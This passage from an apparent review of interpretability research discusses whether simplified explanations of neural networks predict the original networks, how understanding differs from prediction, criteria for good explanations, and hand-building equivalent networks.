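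Friedman and colleagues also tested a simplification that had the opposite error. It made the head attend only to its best match, whereas the original spread some attention over other positions. The simplified version matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so someone who used it to predict the original would have expected too few mistakes there.

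Larger models trained on Java code gave similar results. Simplified versions agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement was worst for a head that seems to help the model repeat earlier words. When Friedman and colleagues simplified this head, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on other languages. But deeply nested Java code caused no noticeable drop, perhaps because brackets in real code are easier to predict from context.

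Friedman and colleagues expect that choosing the simplification using more varied inputs will help in some cases. However, a feature can be important on new inputs even if it accounts for little of the variation between activations. A method that keeps the largest variations would discard that feature.

This objection applies to any approximate, threshold or average claim checked only on a sample. It doesn't refute an exact claim or worst-case bound proved for a stated domain, though neither covers inputs outside that domain.

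### Prediction without intelligibility

Some philosophers think understanding requires more than perfect prediction. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, discusses an example from Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. An oracle that correctly predicted every observation wouldn't count as a scientific theory, because we couldn't grasp how it arrived at its predictions. De Regt and Dieks call a theory intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations.

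Chirimuuta argues that models of the brain have become better at prediction while becoming less intelligible. An early method for reading intended movements from the brain assumed that each neuron has a preferred direction. It added these directions together, giving more weight to neurons that fired faster. If the neuron for "down" fires rapidly and the neuron for "left" fires moderately, anyone can tell that the method will predict a movement down and slightly to the left. Recurrent neural networks now predict movements more accurately, but even the people who build them can't roughly predict the networks' outputs in this way.

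Vision research followed a similar path. Simple models, which add up the light falling on different parts of a neuron's field of view, predicted responses to dots and bars but failed on natural images. Neural networks predict those responses much better. Chirimuuta expects the trade-off between prediction and understanding to last even if researchers learn to write out the function that such a network computes, because the function would still be nonlinear and have many more terms than the simple models.

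These networks are tools for predicting a brain, whereas interpretability researchers want to explain the network itself. The worry still applies if we treat the component as the brain and g as the model. It is most serious for exact prediction, which allows no simplification, and less serious for threshold prediction or approximate prediction with a large ε. The adder explanation is slightly wrong, but it lets us see immediately that the neuron's two inputs matter about equally.

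One reply is that intelligibility is itself a kind of predictive ability. It requires a person to predict roughly what the neuron will do, quickly and without a computer. Researchers could test this by asking people, with and without the explanation, whether raising a certain input would raise the neuron's output.

That reply leaves out Chirimuuta's question of why a neuron computes one function rather than another. For a visual neuron, the answer may be that the function encodes natural scenes efficiently, which a list of correct outputs wouldn't reveal. Some neuroscientists have proposed redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control, but Chirimuuta rejects this because it only changes what the word means.

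### What makes an explanation good?

Chirimuuta concludes that a false but simple model can provide understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set stricter requirements for explanations in mechanistic interpretability, and making testable predictions is only one of four. An explanation must also be about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, and trace a continuous chain of causes.

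They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. In the example with three numbers, both researchers' explanations are behaviourally faithful, but only one can be right about what the neuron computes.

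Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation for researchers to find. The many explanations that Méloux and colleagues found don't directly refute this, because most ignore part of the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to account for all of a network's internal states. But a theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that matching those states is too weak a requirement unless we also limit how explanations map onto activations.

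Several explanations may meet the four requirements, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, proposes ways to choose between them. It gives most weight to three qualities. A good explanation is simple, it is "fruitful", meaning that it predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it, and it is hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

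log P(data | E) − k(E),

where the first term measures how well E predicts the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. If we measure complexity in bits and use base-2 logarithms, a change that adds ten bits has to make the observed data more than 1,024 times as probable to be worthwhile. This discourages people from rescuing a failed explanation by adding exceptions. It is also the earlier count of bits for an explanation and its exceptions, with the sign reversed.

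The simplified bracket models show why fruitfulness is a separate requirement. With four directions, they were simple and accurate on familiar inputs, so they would have scored well if judged only on those inputs.

The paper finds that work on circuits does well on accuracy but poorly on unification, because researchers usually explain each task separately, even when tasks share components.

### Must a person be able to read the explanation?

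Because ARC doubts that people can fully understand most networks, it accepts explanations that only an algorithm can use. It contrasts the "partial, human understanding" that most researchers seek with its own goal of "full, algorithmic understanding".

Lillicrap and Kording disagree with this use of the word "understanding". They argue that compactness has so far been necessary for anything we would call a meaningful understanding, though they allow that a future AI might understand networks that people can't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise to new data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true.

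They also say that the best explanation depends on who will use it, which concepts that person already has and what the explanation is for. This helps narrow the dispute. An algorithm can use an explanation to work out how often a catastrophe detector returns 1, without anyone reading the explanation. But if nobody yet knows which question to ask, someone has to learn enough about the network to notice that something is wrong. An explanation that only an algorithm can use doesn't help with that unless the algorithm can also summarise it.

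People must also decide whether to trust the algorithm's answer. A proof would settle this, even one too long to read, because a program could check it. However, ARC doesn't require its explanations to be proofs. People can check ARC's estimates for common outputs by sampling, but not its estimates for very rare outputs, which would be the most useful.

Neither side has much evidence from large networks. ARC closely predicted only five of the 16 hidden neurons in its 432-parameter network, which supports its doubts about human understanding. But ARC hasn't yet shown that an algorithm can use explanations of trained networks to produce better estimates.

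### Building an equivalent by hand

Some researchers prefer to test understanding by building a working equivalent of the network without training it, rather than by predicting its outputs. Lillicrap and Kording say that a useful language for describing networks would let us write code that directly constructs a network to play Go or recognise images. The hand-written curve detectors were an early test of this kind on part of a network.

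Researchers have also tried to pass this test for memorisation. They used a small network that reads two tokens and has to output a label. The labels are random, so the network can't do better than memorising them. The researchers wrote a procedure that turns any list of pairs and labels into weights, without using gradient descent:

1. It assigns a set of ReLU neurons to each label.
2. It chooses the incoming weights so that a label's neurons all output exactly zero whenever that label is correct.
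3. It makes each active neuron lower the scores of the labels it belongs to.

The correct label then has a score of zero, and a wrong label has a negative score if any of its neurons are active. At 90% accuracy, these networks memorised about a tenth as many pairs as trained networks of the same size, and they did worse still when every answer had to be right. The difference shows how much the researchers still don't know about storing facts efficiently.

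This test avoids part of the objection from compressibility. The way a network stores a random list of facts can have a short description, even though the list itself has none. The builder has to produce the weights by an explicit method, because copying trained weights would defeat the purpose.

Building an equivalent network is not enough to explain a particular trained one. ARC's hand-built network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers was more accurate than the trained network but didn't explain the trained network's accuracy. In the memorisation work, a different construction stored more facts in preliminary tests, but the researchers thought training was very unlikely to produce anything like it. A successful construction shows one way to do a task, but researchers have to intervene on the trained network to find out whether it works that way.
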